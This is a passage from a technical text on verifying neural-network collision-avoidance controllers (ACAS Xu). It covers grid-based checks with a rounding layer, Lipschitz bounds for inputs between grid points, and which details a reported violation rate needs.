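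They tested their method on the ACAS Xu property φ9, which requires the advisory "strong left" when an intruder is near, even if the previous advisory was "weak right". They compared the method with ReluVal, a verifier that computes bounds on a network's output over whole regions of real-valued inputs.

| Check | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal, property φ9 | 0.622 s | 171 s |
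| Rounded controller, 60 states for φ9 | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| Rounded controller, all 860,672 states | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

ReluVal used several processor cores, while the rounded controller used only one. The last row matters most for counting. One pass over all the states gives the output for every possible input, so counting the violations of any property on these inputs and outputs takes little further work. The method also works for any kind of network, because it only runs the network and doesn't analyse its layers.

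The speed depends on the grid being coarse, with angles 9° apart, for example. A grid with 1,001 values in each of five dimensions has about 10¹⁵ states, and a full pass at the same speed would take about 14 years for the small network and 32 for the large one. A thousand processors could finish the small network's pass in five days, but a sixth input would multiply the work by about a thousand.

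The 60 states for φ9 are the grid points inside the property's input box, which contains five distances, two angles, one heading, two speeds for one's own aircraft and three for the intruder. Under Jia and Rinard's own definition, the check should cover all 90 states that some permitted input rounds to. The box allows angles from −22.9° to −8.0°, and the grid has values at −9°, −18° and −27°. Angles between −22.9° and −22.5° round to −27°, which lies outside the box, so the 60-state check omits the 30 states with that angle. Including them would add almost nothing to the running time, and without them the check would miss violations that could occur in flight.

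### What such a check proves

Most verifiers reason about a mathematical model of the network, but Jia and Rinard's check runs the network itself. If it runs on the target implementation, or on an accurate simulation of it, the results already include every rounding error, so the arithmetic needs no separate analysis. This holds only if the deployed program computes in exactly the same way as the tested one. Jia and Rinard evaluated states in batches, whereas an aircraft would probably process one at a time, and the batch size can affect the order of additions. The safest option is to run the check with the deployed batch size.

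Jia and Rinard report that the small network recommends the same advisory as the lookup table for 96.87% of the table's entries, and the large one for 98.54%. An earlier system with only three varying inputs reached 97.9%. Because rounding leaves the table's own entries unchanged, these figures measure how well the networks compress the table, not how rounding affects performance in flight. For the effect of rounding, they rely on earlier simulations in which looking up the nearest table entry avoided collisions effectively. The rounding layer adds about 2% to the network's running time.

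The result holds only for the rounded controller. Without the rounding layer, the network can give a different advisory for an input between two grid points. Bak and Tran (2022) make the same distinction for entire encounters between two aircraft in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They round the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, start from every possible near-collision, and work backwards to see whether the encounter could have begun at a safe distance.

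With this search, Bak and Tran found near-collisions for the original ACAS Xu networks within a minute, and the near-collisions also occurred when they replayed the encounters without rounding. When they restricted the speed of the aircraft controlled by the networks to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes. They note that this does not prove the original, unrounded system safe. For speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they kept refining the grid until they found a near-collision in the unrounded system, at 964.1 feet per second.

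Once rounding is part of the controller, its violating volume is also easy to compute. Every real-valued input has the same outcome as the grid point it rounds to, so the violating volume is the total volume of the cells around the violating points. As a fraction of the whole input volume, it can differ greatly from the violation rate if the grid is uneven. For example, 15 of the 32 distances in the table are 2,000 feet or less, but only distances below 2,500 feet round to them, out of a range of 56,000 feet. A controller that failed at exactly these 15 distances would have a violation rate of 47% and a volume fraction of 4.5%.

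The plain count has its own practical use. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, run their collision-avoidance networks on every grid point and store the correct answer for each error in a small table. The controller checks this table first and uses the network only if the input is not in it. The combined system therefore matches the original lookup table at every grid point, however poor the network is.

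| System | Grid points | Share the networks get right | Size of the correction table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal, 40 networks | 2,151,680 | 99.65% | 1.54 MiB |
| Vertical, 9 networks | 36,481,185 | 97.77% | 221.40 MiB |

These shares imply about 7,500 errors for the horizontal system and about 810,000 for the vertical one. Each error takes up memory whether its cell is large or small, so the size of the table depends on the number of errors, not their volume.

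Christensen and colleagues also round each measurement to the nearest grid point. They state that their guarantee covers only the grid, and they leave extending it to intervals of real-valued inputs for future work. They estimate that a grid for the full ACAS Xu specification would have about 1.2 billion states for each part of the system. At Jia and Rinard's speeds, one pass over such a grid would take 9 to 20 minutes, so checking every state would still be feasible.

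### Inputs between the grid points

Without a rounding layer, finding no violations on a grid proves nothing by itself about the inputs between the grid points, as in the band network example at step 0.1.

Checking grid points can also rule out violations between them if the network has a known Lipschitz constant L, meaning that its outputs for two inputs never differ by more than L times the distance between the inputs. On a one-dimensional grid with step 0.1, every input is within 0.05 of a grid point, so its output is within 0.05 × L of the output there. If outputs below 0 are violations and every grid point has an output of at least 0.05 × L, then no input in the interval violates the property.

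The table applies this rule to the band network and two variants. Each network's output is the distance between x and a fixed point, plus or minus a constant, so L is 1 and the outputs at the grid points must be at least 0.05.

| Output | Smallest output on the grid | Conclusion at step 0.1 | Smallest output anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from 0.55, minus 0.04 | 0.01 | none | −0.04 |
| Distance from 0.55, plus 0.03 | 0.08 | no violations | 0.03 |
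| Distance from 0.5, plus 0.02 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |

The rule correctly gives no guarantee for the band network in the first row. It also gives none for the network in the last row, even though that network has no violations. At step 0.01, the outputs only need to be at least 0.005, and the rule proves this network safe.

The same constant turns a count into a range for the volume fraction. At step 0.1, the band network's outputs at 0.5 and 0.6 are only 0.01, so only the cells around these two points may contain violations. Each cell is 0.1 wide, so the volume fraction is between 0% and 20%. At step 0.01, seven cells certainly lie inside the violating band and two more are undecided, so the range is 7% to 9%. The true value is 8%.

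With more inputs, the points farthest from the grid are the centres of its cells. For k inputs and step h, they are h√k/2 away from the nearest grid point, or half a cell's diagonal. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) derives from this how fine a grid has to be. If a function stays at least s away from violating its condition, a grid is fine enough to prove it when

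L · h√k / 2 ≤ s.

With five inputs between 0 and 1, L = 10, and s = 0.01, this takes 1,120 values per input, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ points in total. If s is 0, meaning the function only just meets its condition, the argument does not guarantee that any finite grid is enough.

*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to image classifiers. As in Murray's certificates, the winning class's lead at each grid point must be large enough to cover any change possible nearby. If it is, every image between the grid points gets the same class as its nearest grid point. The nearest misclassified grid point is then at most half a cell's diagonal farther from a given image than the nearest misclassified image is.

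A small enough L can be hard to find. One can get a valid L for a ReLU network by multiplying together the largest factors by which its layers can stretch a vector, but the product is often much too large, and doubling L halves the permitted step. Murray adds that a network in floating-point arithmetic has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. A deployed network's outputs at the grid points must therefore exceed the required value by at least twice the largest possible rounding error, since rounding can affect the outputs at both the grid points and the inputs between them.

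### What to report with a rate

A violation rate is meaningful only if readers could reproduce it. Earlier examples show how much the rate can depend on details that authors may leave out.

| Detail to state | Example of its effect |
|---|---|
| Input box | The ACAS Xu shares for φ2 apply only to distant, much slower intruders. |
| Scaling | Three decimal digits mean a step of 60 feet after normalisation and a thousandth of a foot before it. |
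| Grid step | For the corner network, the rate is 17.4% at step 0.1 and 13.0% at step 0.01. |
| Endpoints | At step 0.1, the corner network's rate is 17.4% with both endpoints of each axis, 21% without the upper ones and 15% at the cells' midpoints. |
| Arithmetic | The band network has 7, 8 or 9 violating points at step 0.01, depending on how the computer stores the numbers. |

The report should also state the exact output condition, since "at most 0" and "below 0" can give different counts. For 8-bit networks, Shin's results suggest also naming the processor and the software that ran the network. A volume fraction can be reported without a step or endpoints, but it needs the box, the coordinates and the arithmetic that the analysis assumed. Both fractions weight all permitted inputs equally, although some occur more often than others in real use.

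A complete statement for the corner network could read, "When the unscaled inputs x₁ and x₂ each run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, including both endpoints, and the arithmetic is exact, the output is at most 0 at 21 of the 121 grid points (17.4%)."
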